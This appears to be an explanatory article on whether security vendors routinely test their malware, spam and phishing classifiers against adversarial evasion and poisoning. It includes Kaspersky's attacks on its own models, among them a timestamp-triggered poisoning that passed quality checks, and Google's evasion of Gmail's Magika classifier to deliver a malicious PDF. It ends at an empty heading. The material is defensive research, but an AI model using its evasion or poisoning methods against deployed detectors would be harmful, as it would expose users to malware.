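# Whether security vendors routinely test their machine-learning classifiers against attackers

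## Classifiers in security products and what standard practice would mean

Antivirus programs, email filters, phishing filters and network monitors separate harmful material from harmless material, and they use classifiers for much of this work. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a file or an email, to a class, such as malicious or benign. It learns to do this from a large collection of labelled examples. People who write malware and phishing pages can keep changing what they send until the classifier makes a mistake. A robustness test measures how often such attacks would succeed. The tester deliberately alters the classifier's inputs or its training data to cause errors, then counts them.

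Whether security vendors routinely test their classifiers against attackers is hard to establish. "Testing" and "red teaming" each cover several activities, some of which don't involve the classifier, and "routinely" could mean anything from once a year to before every model release.

### Where the classifiers sit

An endpoint product is security software that runs on a computer, such as antivirus or endpoint detection and response (EDR), which records activity on the machine so that defenders can spot an intruder. According to Microsoft, its Defender Antivirus uses small models on the device to classify files within milliseconds, with separate models for Windows programs, PowerShell scripts, Office macros, PDF files and other types that attackers often abuse. If their results are inconclusive, the software sends the file's metadata, or the file itself, to Microsoft's cloud service. Larger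 models there analyse a summary of the file, its full contents, or its behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can run without doing harm. The product also has components that don't use machine learning, such as expert-written rules and a monitor for suspicious sequences of actions, so another layer may still catch a file that fools one classifier. Microsoft's description does not give each layer's share of the detections, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much one fooled classifier would matter.

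Email filters were among the first security products to use machine-learning classifiers. Researchers were already evading simple spam classifiers in 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy AI 100-2. *Adversarial Machine Learning* also describes a commercial phishing detector that combines several models, each analysing a different aspect of a webpage's image, and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Network monitors use classifiers to detect intrusions, traffic between malware and its operators, and the machine-generated domain names that networks of infected computers use to find their controllers.

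### From an input to a verdict

Most classifiers work on features, a list of measurements that software extracts from a file or an email. *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* (Park and Yener, 2020) divides these into static features, taken from the file at rest (short byte sequences, program instructions, embedded network addresses), and dynamic features, taken from running it (files changed, processes started, data sent). An older Microsoft account of its antivirus lists file size, the number of sections in the file, and entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public research dataset of 3.2 million files, represents each Windows program as a list of 2,568 numbers.

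The model uses the features to compute an output, usually a score. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) explains that some of the company's models output only "clean" or "malware", while others give a probability for each class. If the output is a score, someone has to choose a threshold above which the product treats the input as malicious. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more clean files.

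Two numbers describe a classifier's performance: the detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs it flags. If a company's computers hold a million clean files, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces 10 false alarms, which an analyst can clear in a morning. A rate of 1% produces 10,000, and the analyst would struggle to find a hundred genuine detections among them.

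A detection rate and a false positive rate mean little unless they are reported together. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the model released with EMBER2024 detects 94.48% of the malicious test files at a false positive rate of 1%. That rate is reasonable for comparing research models, but few customers would tolerate it. Robustness results also need a false positive rate, because a vendor can make a classifier look harder to fool by lowering its detection threshold.

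### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by when they happen. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker alters a malicious input so that the classifier labels it benign. An input altered to cause a misclassification is called an adversarial example.

Adversarial attacks became famous through images, where an attacker can slightly change any pixel and still have a picture. Park and Yener point out that changing one arbitrary byte of a program may stop it from running, so an attacker needs functionality-preserving changes, which leave the malware working as before. They add that many published attacks produce only an altered list of features, not an actual program. Turning that list back into a working file is a hard problem with no unique solution, and an attack that stops short of it poses no immediate threat.

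Attackers can evade classifiers with simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 webpage samples that the commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimization methods common in the academic literature.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts data into the training set so that the resulting classifier errs as the attacker wants. In an early demonstration against spam filters, researchers wrote spam full of words from legitimate mail, and a filter trained on it began to flag legitimate messages. With malware, the attacker does not need to control the labels, because anyone can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence service and antivirus signatures will label them. The taxonomy records real attempts of both sorts. Attackers sent millions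 of emails to skew Gmail's spam classifier, and someone submitted near-identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products, so that the service would misclassify the family. Both attacks relied on the model being continuously updated with newly received samples.

How dangerous an attack is depends on what the attacker must know beforehand. In the white-box case, the attacker knows the whole model, including its training data and architecture. This is rarely realistic, but testers use it to find the worst case. In the black-box case, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be scores or just verdicts. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Grey-box covers everything in between. The important grey-box case for security products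 is one where the attacker knows which features the software extracts but not the model that uses them.

An attacker without access to the real model can also use a transfer attack, which means training a substitute model, developing the attack on it, and then using that attack against the real one. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and a robustness result without one is almost impossible to interpret.

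### Four activities that share a name

NIST's glossary describes red teaming as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws in an AI system. That description could cover at least four activities in a security company.

An accuracy test on held-out data checks a classifier against labelled examples that were not used in training. Joyce and colleagues trained on files from the first 52 weeks of their collection and tested on files from the last 12, so the test malware was newer than the training malware. They also assembled a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first, and the released model does substantially worse on these. Testing on this set is still an accuracy test, though a harder one, because nobody altered the files in response to the model.

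In a penetration test, specialists try to break into the software itself, for example through a bug in the code that opens files or a badly protected update server. In intruder emulation, a team carries out the steps of a realistic break-in on a computer that runs the product, and records which steps the product detects or blocks. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs its ATT&CK Evaluations this way, and Microsoft advertises "100 percent protection coverage" in the 2023 round. Such an exercise scores the whole product, so an alert from a hand-written rule counts as much as one from a classifier.

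To test a classifier's robustness, the tester alters malicious inputs that the classifier normally detects, trying to get them past it, and reports how many get through. In a poisoning test, the tester alters the training data instead.

Vendors do not distinguish between these terms. Microsoft advises customers who are "pen-testing" Defender to run one trial with no human analysts involved, to see how effective the antivirus engine is by itself. That trial measures detection and has little to do with finding vulnerabilities in the software. When a company says it red-teams its products, readers cannot tell from the phrase alone which of the four it means.

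A classifier's accuracy on held-out files can be very different from its accuracy under attack. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, trained a classifier to recognise Mokes, a malware family, and it made no errors on held-out files. They then ran an attack program that tries changes that preserve a file's functionality, such as appending harmless content or renaming a section, until the classifier passes the file. The program then removes the unnecessary changes. It succeeded on 95.83% of the malicious files, with about 16 queries per success.

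If that classifier were part of an endpoint product, only the robustness test would expose its weakness. It has passed its accuracy test perfectly. Penetration testers would have nothing to report, because padding a file with harmless content exploits no bug. The product could also do well in an intruder emulation, since the emulation team would probably not have tailored its tools to this classifier, and if a tool got past it, the behaviour rules might still catch the intruder a few steps later.

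The accuracy and evasion figures in this case were measured, but the two steps between them are inferred. The measurements are also limited. Jurečková and colleagues attacked a research model trained on a few hundred files, their percentages imply only about fifty malicious test files per family, and they picked families on which the attack was already known to work. The case therefore shows that the gap can exist, but not how wide it is in commercial products. Vassilev and colleagues note that researchers have evaded two such products, Cylance's malware model and Proofpoint's email protection.

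### Five criteria for standard practice

Robustness testing would count as standard practice if most vendors did it for each model release, used adaptive attacks, let a bad result delay the release, and allowed someone outside the company to check the work. This definition is deliberately demanding. A weaker one, requiring only that some vendors sometimes attack their own models, would be easily met and would tell a customer almost nothing.

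The claim is about most vendors, so one company's detailed blog post cannot settle it, and the companies that publish are probably the ones with the most to show. Better evidence would be a survey with a known list of vendors and a decent response rate, or comparable disclosures from companies that together hold most of the market. The answer may also depend on whether vendors or customers are counted. If five large vendors test their classifiers and fifty small ones do not, most computers could have a tested classifier even though most vendors do not test.

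Repeating the tests matters because each result applies only to the model that was attacked. Vendors have to retrain their classifiers, which lose accuracy on malware newer than their training data, and retraining changes their weaknesses in ways that are hard to predict. Jurečková and colleagues tried one round of adversarial training, which means training the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The evasion rate fell from 95.83% to 6.25% for the malware family Mokes, but only from 96% to 90% for DCRat. Test results with dates and model versions would show that a vendor repeats its tests, as would a build process that runs the attacks automatically. For cloud models that change continuously, the meaning of "release" is less clear, and the sensible reading is any retrained model that reaches customers.

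An adaptive attack is one that the tester redesigns using knowledge of the defence. Without one, a test mainly shows that the vendor has fixed the last problem it found. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that looked strong against weak attacks and then failed against better ones, including 13 that a single team circumvented. The DCRat figure of 90% came from running the attack afresh against the retrained model. Replaying the old batch of altered files might well have made the model look better, because it had just trained on files of that kind. Evidence for this criterion would be a written threat model and an account of how the testers changed their attack once they knew the defence. A list of off-the-shelf attack tools would not be enough.

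A release gate is a test that a model must pass before it ships. Vendors need one because robustness usually involves a trade-off. Vassilev and colleagues warn that adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, and a product manager weighing more false alarms against a hypothetical attacker will be tempted to ship the less robust model. A written pass mark, a named person with the authority to stop a release, or a record of a model that the vendor held back would each be evidence of a gate. A fair objection is that holding back a new model leaves customers with an old one that misses this month's malware. A gate can allow for that with documented exceptions, as long as they aren't granted every time.

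Outside checking matters because nearly everything else on the list depends on the vendor's word. Microsoft, for example, says that its cloud service includes "adversary-hardened" models, but the description includes no evasion rate, false positive rate or threat model, so readers cannot check the claim. Outside checking does not require vendors to publish successful attacks, which they reasonably worry would give those attacks to criminals. An auditor could see the results in confidence, or a laboratory could repeat the test on a given model version and report only the rates and the conditions. The report has to include the conditions because testers in this field start from different assumptions and use different methods, so their results routinely cannot be compared.

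## How a robustness test is carried out

The result of a robustness test depends on how the tester decides which attacker to imitate, what to attack, which changes to allow and how long to let the attack program search. After measuring the result, the vendor can harden the classifier, attack it again and decide whether to release it. A weak choice at almost any of these steps makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

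### The attacker and the target

Testers first define the threat model, which for a security product depends largely on where the classifier runs. *How to confuse antimalware neural networks* (2021), by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky, describes three cases. If the product installs the model on the customer's computer, an attacker can reverse-engineer the software and recover the model, as researchers at Skylight did with Cylance's antivirus. A white-box test is then realistic. If the product computes features on the computer and sends only those to the vendor's cloud, the attacker can work out what the features are and get a verdict on any file by scanning it, which is a grey-box attack. If the product sends whole files, the attacker sees only verdicts. Kaspersky judged this black-box attack the most difficult and tested the other two.

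If a vendor ships its model to every customer, black-box tests alone will overstate the model's robustness. White-box tests can understate it, because few real attackers know everything about a model. One way around this is to test against several attackers with different levels of knowledge. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built an open detector called OBELISK, which imitates the usual design of commercial products. It checks a file against signatures, then runs a classifier on static features and, if necessary, another on the file's behaviour. The least informed attacker practises on a substitute model. Others have extracted the signatures or the static classifier, and the best informed attacker has both. Evasion became more effective as the attackers learned more, so a vendor can compare the results to get some idea of how much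 its protection relies on secrecy.

The tester also has to choose between attacking one model and attacking the whole product. Testing one model is quick, and it is clear what failed. But Ponte and colleagues argue that such a test can underestimate or overestimate the product's safety. Content that fools the static classifier may set off a signature, making the product safer than the test suggests. The product may also be less safe, since an attacker can concentrate on the files that get past every stage. OBELISK's faster versions send a file to the slow behavioural stage only when the static classifier is unsure about it, so an attacker who gets a confidently benign score never faces that stage.

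Attacking the whole product is slow. Ponte and colleagues allowed up to 500 queries for each of 700 malicious files. At five seconds per query, one attack would take a single machine about 20 days, so they developed their attacks on smaller targets and then transferred them to the whole product. The test of Gmail's file-type classifier, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), also relied on transferred attacks.

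Whole-product results are also hard for outsiders to interpret. In *URET*, Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) presented an IBM toolkit that searches for sequences of permitted changes. They used it to make 38 altered malware files that fooled a research classifier, then scanned the files with the products on VirusTotal. The average detection rate was 82% for the original files and 58% for the altered ones. Those products combine signatures with classifiers, so the drop doesn't show how the classifiers alone performed. A vendor can avoid this problem by recording each component's verdict.

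### Changes that leave the malware working

Next, the tester lists the changes that the attacker may make. Windows program files have unused space and optional parts, so a tester can add a section or extend a header without touching the malicious code. More recent attacks alter the code itself. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, used one called MalGuise, which reroutes some of a program's function calls through added instructions that have no effect. They say adversarial training already works well against several older attacks that edit bytes or instructions, which is partly why attackers have turned to program structure. A vendor that tests only with the older changes may be using attacks that its classifier already resists.

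Some mistakes make the attack look more effective than it is. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of Windows malware detectors, left out certain attacks partly because they are known to corrupt files. In a careless test, a corrupted file that gets past the classifier counts as an evasion, even though it can no longer do harm. Testers can avoid this mistake by running the altered files in a sandbox and checking that they still do what the originals did.

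*EXE-Bench* also describes an error that inflates a classifier's robustness score. Some models read only part of each file, so they never process attack content added outside that part. A tester should check that the change reached the model's input.

Many tests skip the file and alter only its list of features. This is faster, and it lets the tester use gradient attacks, which calculate how a small change in each feature would move the score. But there may be no working file that matches the altered list. Eykholt and colleagues saw signs of this problem with a classifier that spots machine-generated domain names. Their most thorough search succeeded 85% of the time when it looked directly for names that fooled the classifier, but only 56% of the time when it looked for names whose features came close to lists produced by a gradient attack. This was probably in part because some of those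 lists corresponded to no possible name.

### The attack and its budget

An attack program searches the permitted changes for a combination that the classifier lets through. With white-box access, it can follow the gradient. Without it, the program tries changes, checks the score or verdict, and keeps the changes that help. The result depends heavily on the quality of the search. On the same domain-name classifier, with at most three changes per name, a random search fooled the model 23% of the time, while the thorough search fooled it 85% of the time. A vendor that had tried only the random search could truthfully have reported that its classifier withstood about three in four attacks.

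The budget limits how many queries the program may make, how long it may run or how much it may change the input. Ponte and colleagues allowed 500 queries. Li and colleagues allowed MalGuise 40 tries in each of six rounds and let files grow by no more than 5%. No single budget is correct, but a vendor can at least relate it to what its product would let an attacker do, such as how many scans one account can request before someone notices.

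Reporting results over a range of budgets is better still, because the choice of a single budget may determine which defence looks best. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) tested several defences this way and found that their ranking changed with the budget. One did well when the attacker could make only a few changes, and a different one did best when the attacker could make many.

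A tester also needs more than one kind of attack. Li and colleagues tested AdvDA, a detector designed to keep up with new malware using few labelled samples. MalGuise evaded it only 13% of the time, while PGD, a standard white-box gradient attack, evaded it 100% of the time. PGD's result comes from altered features, so it may include inputs that no real program could produce. Still, a vendor that had run only MalGuise would have had no warning of the weakness.

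Li and colleagues also checked that the 13% was genuine. They ran MalGuise against another classifier, on which MalGuise's developers had reported high success, and got an evasion rate above 90%. More testers should do this, because a broken attack and a robust classifier produce the same low number. Gradient attacks are especially prone to this problem. Eykholt and colleagues recount how early defences for image classifiers seemed very effective because they hid the gradient from the attack. Other researchers then approximated the gradient and broke the defences.

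### Measuring the result

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of originally detected malware that evades detection after the attack. It leaves out files that the classifier missed from the start, since the attacker had no need to alter those. To see how well the classifier protects anyone, combine it with the detection rate:

detection rate under attack = detection rate × (1 − attack success rate)

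Both figures must come from the same threshold, and therefore the same false positive rate.

Comparing two classifiers takes more care, because each detects a different set of files. A model that detects only blatant malware may have a low attack success rate simply because blatant malware is harder to disguise. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only files that all nine of their models detected. This makes the comparison fair, but the shared set had only 54 files in one month, and it consists of the malware that was easiest to detect. Attack success rates are probably lower on this set than on a typical sample.

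For a 2021 test, Kaspersky built a neural network similar to its product model and trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. The features covered each file's header, the sizes and byte statistics of its sections, and the text strings inside it. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the network detected about 60% of the malware in the test collection.

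The main attack was white-box and could add sections and strings but not remove anything. At each step it used the gradient to push the features towards a benign score, then corrected impossible values, such as byte counts that did not match the size of a section. The attack reduced the network's detections by about 89%, from 60 of every 100 malicious files to about 7.

Kaspersky then restricted the attack to see which features were responsible. The last column below applies each result to the same 60 detected files.

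| What the attack could add | Detections removed | Files still detected, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Sections and strings | 89% | about 7 |
| Strings only | 80% | 12 |
| Sections only | 73% | about 16 |
| Average sections, one per group of similar ones | 25–30% | 42–45 |
| One average section for every file | 17% | about 50 |

The bottom two rows show whether an attacker could skip the search and paste the same content into every file. Kaspersky averaged the sections its attack had produced and added the result to other malware, with little success. This is good news for defenders, but Kaspersky acknowledged that averaging is a naive way to look for a universal section. A better method might have found one.

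For the grey-box test, Kaspersky trained substitute networks with different layers on a fresh collection of files. It labelled the files either with a full product scan or with the original network's verdicts. Attacks developed on the substitutes also worked on the original. They needed more steps than the white-box attack but had similar success rates and sometimes did better, so keeping such a model in the cloud would not have protected it much.

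Kaspersky altered lists of features but never built the corresponding files, so the 89% figure could be too high if some of the altered lists match no working program. It could also be too low, because a real attacker can do more than add features. The figure describes one network on its own, and Kaspersky stressed that its products have other layers of protection.

Testers have better tools now than in 2021. URET can alter actual programs, as can the public library of attacks on Windows malware classifiers that Ponte and colleagues used. MalGuise rewrites parts of a program's code, and OBELISK gives researchers a complete pipeline to attack. A vendor repeating Kaspersky's test today would have little reason to limit it to the feature list.

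### Hardening by adversarial training

Once a test has found a weakness, the vendor can try to reduce it. Kaspersky first tried distillation, which trains a new network on the scores of the old one, but the attack fooled the new network just as easily. Adding random sections and strings to the training data didn't work either. A third method partly worked. The team scored each file several times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and the scores of altered files varied more. This variation could identify half of the altered malware, but it also flagged about 10% of the unaltered malware. If it flagged clean programs equally often, the false alarm rate would be 10,000 times the one Kaspersky had chosen.

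The most common approach is adversarial training, which retrains the classifier on correctly labelled adversarial examples. The examples must come from a good attack, because the classifier learns to resist only what the vendor shows it. *REPLICANT* (2026), which trains an automated attacker by reinforcement learning, found that training on a varied set of altered files protected better against an unfamiliar attack than training on files produced by optimising each sample separately. Adversarial training also reduced the classifier's initial performance on unaltered files.

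Training on real altered inputs works better than training on altered features. The domain-name classifier in Eykholt and colleagues' experiments started with 92% accuracy on ordinary names and 19% on names altered to fool it. Training on altered features raised accuracy on altered names to 29% but lowered accuracy on ordinary names to 82%. Training on real altered names raised accuracy on altered names to 45% with no loss on ordinary ones.

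How much adversarial training reduces detection depends heavily on how the vendor does it. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, found almost no reduction. They attacked each classifier with eight methods and measured the share of files it still detected after all eight. For gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model, the share was 75% without a defence. Adversarial training produced models that resisted about 95% of attacks, with no loss in the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random malicious file above a random benign one.

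An AUC is a weak guarantee for a security product, though. It averages over every possible threshold, while a vendor uses thresholds where false positives are very rare. A model could lose detections at those thresholds with hardly any effect on its AUC.

Li and colleagues measured detection at false positive rates between 0.5% and 2%, which is closer to real use, and they found costs ranging from small to severe:

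| Adversarial training of AdvDA | Evasion by the same attack | Loss in detection rate, unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|
| Recent malware altered with MalGuise | 13% falls to 5% | up to 4 points |
| Recent and older malware altered with MalGuise | 13% falls to 3% | 32 to 44 points |
| PGD, small changes | 100% falls to between 2% and 40% | up to 8 points |

Altering the older malware as well added little robustness and made the classifier unfit for ordinary use. Each monthly update took 18.4 hours, 76.8 times as long as training without a defence, and most of that time was spent generating the altered files. When Li and colleagues trained against larger PGD changes, detection fell by 10 to 16 points.

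None of this protection carried over to the other attack. The models trained on MalGuise files still failed against PGD every time, and the models trained on PGD were not reliably better against MalGuise than the undefended one. Even against PGD, one model trained on small changes let through 70% of the malware, at a 2% false positive rate, when the attacker made larger changes. The same method trained on the larger changes let through 9%. A vendor that says it uses adversarial training therefore tells customers very little unless it also names the attacks.

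### Monotone models

Most of the attacks above add harmless content to malware until the benign signs outweigh the malicious ones. A monotone model prevents this because its malware score can never fall when someone adds content. If x and x′ are two feature lists, and every number in x′ is at least as large as the matching number in x, then the model f must satisfy f(x′) ≥ f(x). In 2021, Kaspersky said that using such models as a defence would make its own attack unworkable.

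The guarantee also requires features that an attacker cannot lower by adding content to a file. Suppose a feature records the proportion of a file's text that is the letter "e". An attacker can lower it by adding text without that letter, so a monotone model built on the feature can still give the altered file a lower score. Gimenez and colleagues found this problem in the widely used EMBER features, some of which are proportions of this kind. Monotone gradient-boosted trees resisted all eight attacks on only 73.5% of the files, slightly fewer than ordinary trees. When the researchers switched to 40 features chosen because attackers cannot easily lower them, the monotone trees resisted every attack, but their AUC was 76.2%, against 92.3% for ordinary trees on the same features. The ordinary trees resisted the attacks on 99% of the files, so in this test the monotone trees gained one percentage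 point of robustness and lost 16 points of AUC. Their guarantee also covers additions that nobody has tried yet.

Monotone models lose accuracy because they cannot count any feature as evidence that a program is legitimate. Suppose a legitimate program and a piece of malware share a suspicious feature, but only the legitimate program has other features that explain it. Unlike a monotone model, an ordinary classifier can count those other features in the program's favor.

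*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, an Android malware classifier designed to reduce this drawback. MalSets turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers and keeps only the highest value in each position across all features. Adding a harmless feature can't lower a maximum, so it can't remove the malicious evidence. A final layer with no negative weights then computes the score. The table gives the results on unaltered apps as F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct.

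| Type of model | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% |
| MalSets design | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% |

A white-box attack that added pieces of benign apps evaded nearly all the unconstrained models more than 95% of the time, but never evaded a monotone model. MalSets also did slightly better on unaltered apps than the ordinary neural network it was derived from, 38.4% against 37.5%. A vendor using that older network could therefore have gained robustness without doing worse on unaltered apps, but a vendor switching from the best unconstrained model would still lose a fifth of that model's F1.

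Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only Android apps and that the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious features. The 0% follows mathematically from allowing only additions, so it doesn't show resistance to evasion in general. Monotone models also don't protect against poisoning.

### Attacking the hardened classifier

The vendor then has to attack the new model from the beginning, with an attack adapted to the defence. For adversarial training, that could mean larger changes or a different type of change. Li and colleagues used 5 steps of PGD in training and 20 in the evaluation, so that the classifier would face a stronger attack than it had trained on. If the defence adds a second model to detect altered files, the attack has to fool both models at once. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* tested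 defences this way, and with no limit on the number of changes, the attack succeeded 94.56% of the time against even the best of them.

Herzog and colleagues also rewrote the white-box attack to exploit the structure of their own model, MalSets. Each step then took about a thousandth of the computation required by the usual procedure for neural networks. The attack still never succeeded, which is stronger evidence of robustness than the failure of an attack designed for another model.

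They also tested the detectors when analysts label some of the attacked apps and the vendor retrains every month. This helped some detectors a lot. The evasion rate fell from 100% to 26% for one, DRMD, but stayed at 100% for Drebin, a linear detector. So a vendor can't assume that routine retraining will fix a weakness.

### Testing for poisoning

Poisoning tests follow a different procedure because the attack happens before the model is trained. The tester adds a known amount of poisoned data to a copy of the training set, trains a model on it, and checks whether the vendor's normal tests would have detected the poisoning. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, an article on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, also from 2021, describes such a test of DeepQuarantine. This neural network holds back suspicious emails so that the company's spam filters have time to update before a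 second scan. It uses only technical headers, including the message's identifier and the name of the program that sent it.

The weak point was that Kaspersky's anti-spam system automatically labels DeepQuarantine's training emails according to its own verdicts. In the test scenario, an attacker wants a rival company's legitimate mail to end up in quarantine. The attacker sends obvious spam with headers that imitate the rival's. The system correctly labels it as spam, and the next version of DeepQuarantine learns to associate those headers with spam.

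This simple approach, which the article calls model skewing, worked only after about 5% of the training data was poisoned. If the training set had 100 million messages, the attacker would need to send 5 million, and Kaspersky thought its monitoring would probably detect this. The team then added a trigger. Some mail programs put a timestamp in the message identifier, so the testers gave the poisoned messages a timestamp matching the new model's release date. The model learned to treat the rival's mail as suspicious on that day, and the attack needed only 0.1% of the data, or 100,000 messages in the same example.

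In both experiments, the model's precision (the share of its spam verdicts that were correct) and recall (the share of spam that it caught) hardly changed. This was partly because when the poisoned model flagged a message with the rival's headers, that counted as correct. Kaspersky had put the same proportion of poisoned messages, with the same "spam" labels, into the test data as into the training data, since in practice both come from the same stream of email.

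Kaspersky then looked for a check that would catch the attack. Standard statistical tests did not help, because on large samples they found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data. The team had more success with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. They compared the old and new models' scores on legitimate email and checked whether the distance was larger than the normal variation between clean versions. This detected most of the poisoned models. It missed those whose trigger was a timestamp set a year ahead, because such a model behaves normally until that date. Trial releases to a small group of customers would miss them for the same reason, so Kaspersky turned to auditing the training data itself for possible triggers.

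The percentages depend on one model and its headers, and they are five years old. The underlying problem applies to any vendor that labels its training data with its own products' verdicts and then tests on data from the same source.

### Deciding on release

By this stage the vendor has several measurements for each candidate model, and they may favor different models. Li and colleagues' results for MalGuise show how close the decision can be. Assume, for illustration, that the undefended classifier detects 80 of 100 malicious files and that the milder form of adversarial training lowers detection by the full 4 points. If every attacker used MalGuise, the undefended model would catch about 70 files and the hardened one about 72. If nobody did, the figures would be 80 and 76. The hardened model catches more only when attackers have used MalGuise on more than about 60% of all malware. The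 model given the more thorough training has the lowest attack success rate of the three, but it would catch at most 48 files.

PGD, a more damaging attack, evaded the undefended model every time, so hardening is worth losing several points of detection even if only a small share of attackers could carry out an equivalent attack on real files. Vendors rarely know that share and have to estimate it from the malware they collect, which excludes whatever evaded them.

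A release gate therefore needs at least a minimum detection rate on unaltered malware and a minimum under attack, both at the false positive rate that customers will experience. Kaspersky's poisoning test adds a comparison with the previous model on legitimate files or emails. Securelist also recommends checking whether the release criteria themselves would detect an attack. The DeepQuarantine team did this by putting poisoned models through the company's usual quality checks, which the models passed.

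## The test of Gmail's file-type classifier

In October 2025, researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, which tests a classifier that Gmail was already using. They altered real files and, with Gmail's permission, sent one through the live service. Kaspersky's 2021 attack had altered only lists of features. The paper also compares six defences, one of which now protects Gmail.

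Gmail's classifier, Magika, identifies a file's type, such as PDF, Word document or Windows program, but doesn't determine whether the file is malicious. Gmail uses the type to choose which malware scanner examines the file.

### Why the file type matters

*Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), written by the Google developers who built the model, reports that Gmail's attachment scanner processes hundreds of billions of files every week. The most thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on all of them, so Gmail works in three stages. A quick signature check catches known malware. Magika and some older file-type detectors then identify each remaining file's type. Finally, a scanner that specialises in that type looks for malware.

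The second stage is hard because a file carries no reliable label of its type. Anyone can change a file's extension, and older detectors rely on handwritten rules that may fail if someone adds a single space to code. Magika was clearly better than these detectors on ordinary files. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that each day it sends the Microsoft Office document scanners several million files that the older methods would have missed.

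But a good scanner is no use against a file it never receives. Suppose, for illustration, that Gmail's PDF scanner detects 95% of malicious PDFs, and that the other scanners, which look for different signs, detect 5% of them. With perfect routing, the detection rate is 95%. If an attacker tricks Magika into misrouting 90% of malicious PDFs, the rate becomes

(0.10 × 95%) + (0.90 × 5%) = 14%

even though nobody has found a weakness in the PDF scanner. The attacker only has to fool a small general-purpose network, which is probably much easier than fooling the specialist.

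### Changing a few bytes

Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, 512 each from the start, middle and end, which keeps it fast however large the file is. The version the team tested recognised 113 file types, with an average F1 of 99% on 1.2 million ordinary files. The robustness test used 1,130 files, 10 of each type.

The test was white-box, which was realistic because any attacker could have downloaded the model and practised on it in private. Google had published Magika's code and weights, and Gmail was running the same model. The team guessed that Gmail used Magika and confirmed it by sending sample files through Gmail to see whether it behaved like the public version.

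The attack is a modified version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding text that makes a language model misbehave when added to a request. This version changes bytes within a file instead. In each round, it uses the gradient to find the bytes that most influence Magika's output, tries other values for them, and keeps the change that moves the output furthest from the correct type.

In the first experiment the attack could change any byte, even if the file would no longer open. Five changed bytes were enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files, and fewer than three were enough for over half.

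The second experiment required the files to keep working. The attack could change only bytes that don't affect what a file does, such as comments in a PDF, file names in a ZIP archive, or text attached to an image. Some formats have few such bytes, so the team first wrote a separate procedure to rearrange files and make room in each of seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and ELF, the format of Linux programs. The attack eventually succeeded on every file, and 13 changed bytes were enough for 90%.

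This attack therefore seems to have needed about eight more bytes to meet the requirement that had undermined many earlier attacks on malware classifiers. The comparison is rough because the first figure covers 113 file types and the second covers only seven, which do not include Windows programs.

The number of changed bytes is also a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Keeping changes small matters in an altered photograph because a person might notice large ones, but nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment, and malware with 1,000 altered bytes is as harmful as malware with 13. The difficult part was probably learning each format well enough to make room for the changes. The team acknowledges this problem and uses the measure mainly to compare defences.

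### Sending a malicious PDF through Gmail

The percentages above measure how often Magika misclassified files. To find out whether a misclassified file would get through, the team tried to deliver a malicious PDF.

Gmail's other checks complicated the test. Gmail rejected a file named sample.exe, and it seemed to send any malicious PDF with a .pdf extension to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification. The team therefore removed the extension. They also chose a PDF from VirusTotal that popular antivirus products didn't detect, so that it would pass the signature check, and altered it so that both Magika and traditional file-type tools would misidentify it. Gmail delivered the altered file to a second account that the team controlled.

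The recipient still has to open a file with no extension. On Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, the file opened in the PDF viewer because the system identified its type from its contents. On other systems, the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to put the extension back, and some people would be suspicious of such a file.

This demonstration shows that a file could get through Gmail this way, but one file isn't enough to estimate a success rate. The team also doesn't report sending the same PDF without an extension and without the adversarial bytes for comparison. Popular antivirus products had already missed this PDF, so Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too. The evidence that Magika could be fooled is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much this weakened Gmail.

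### Six defences

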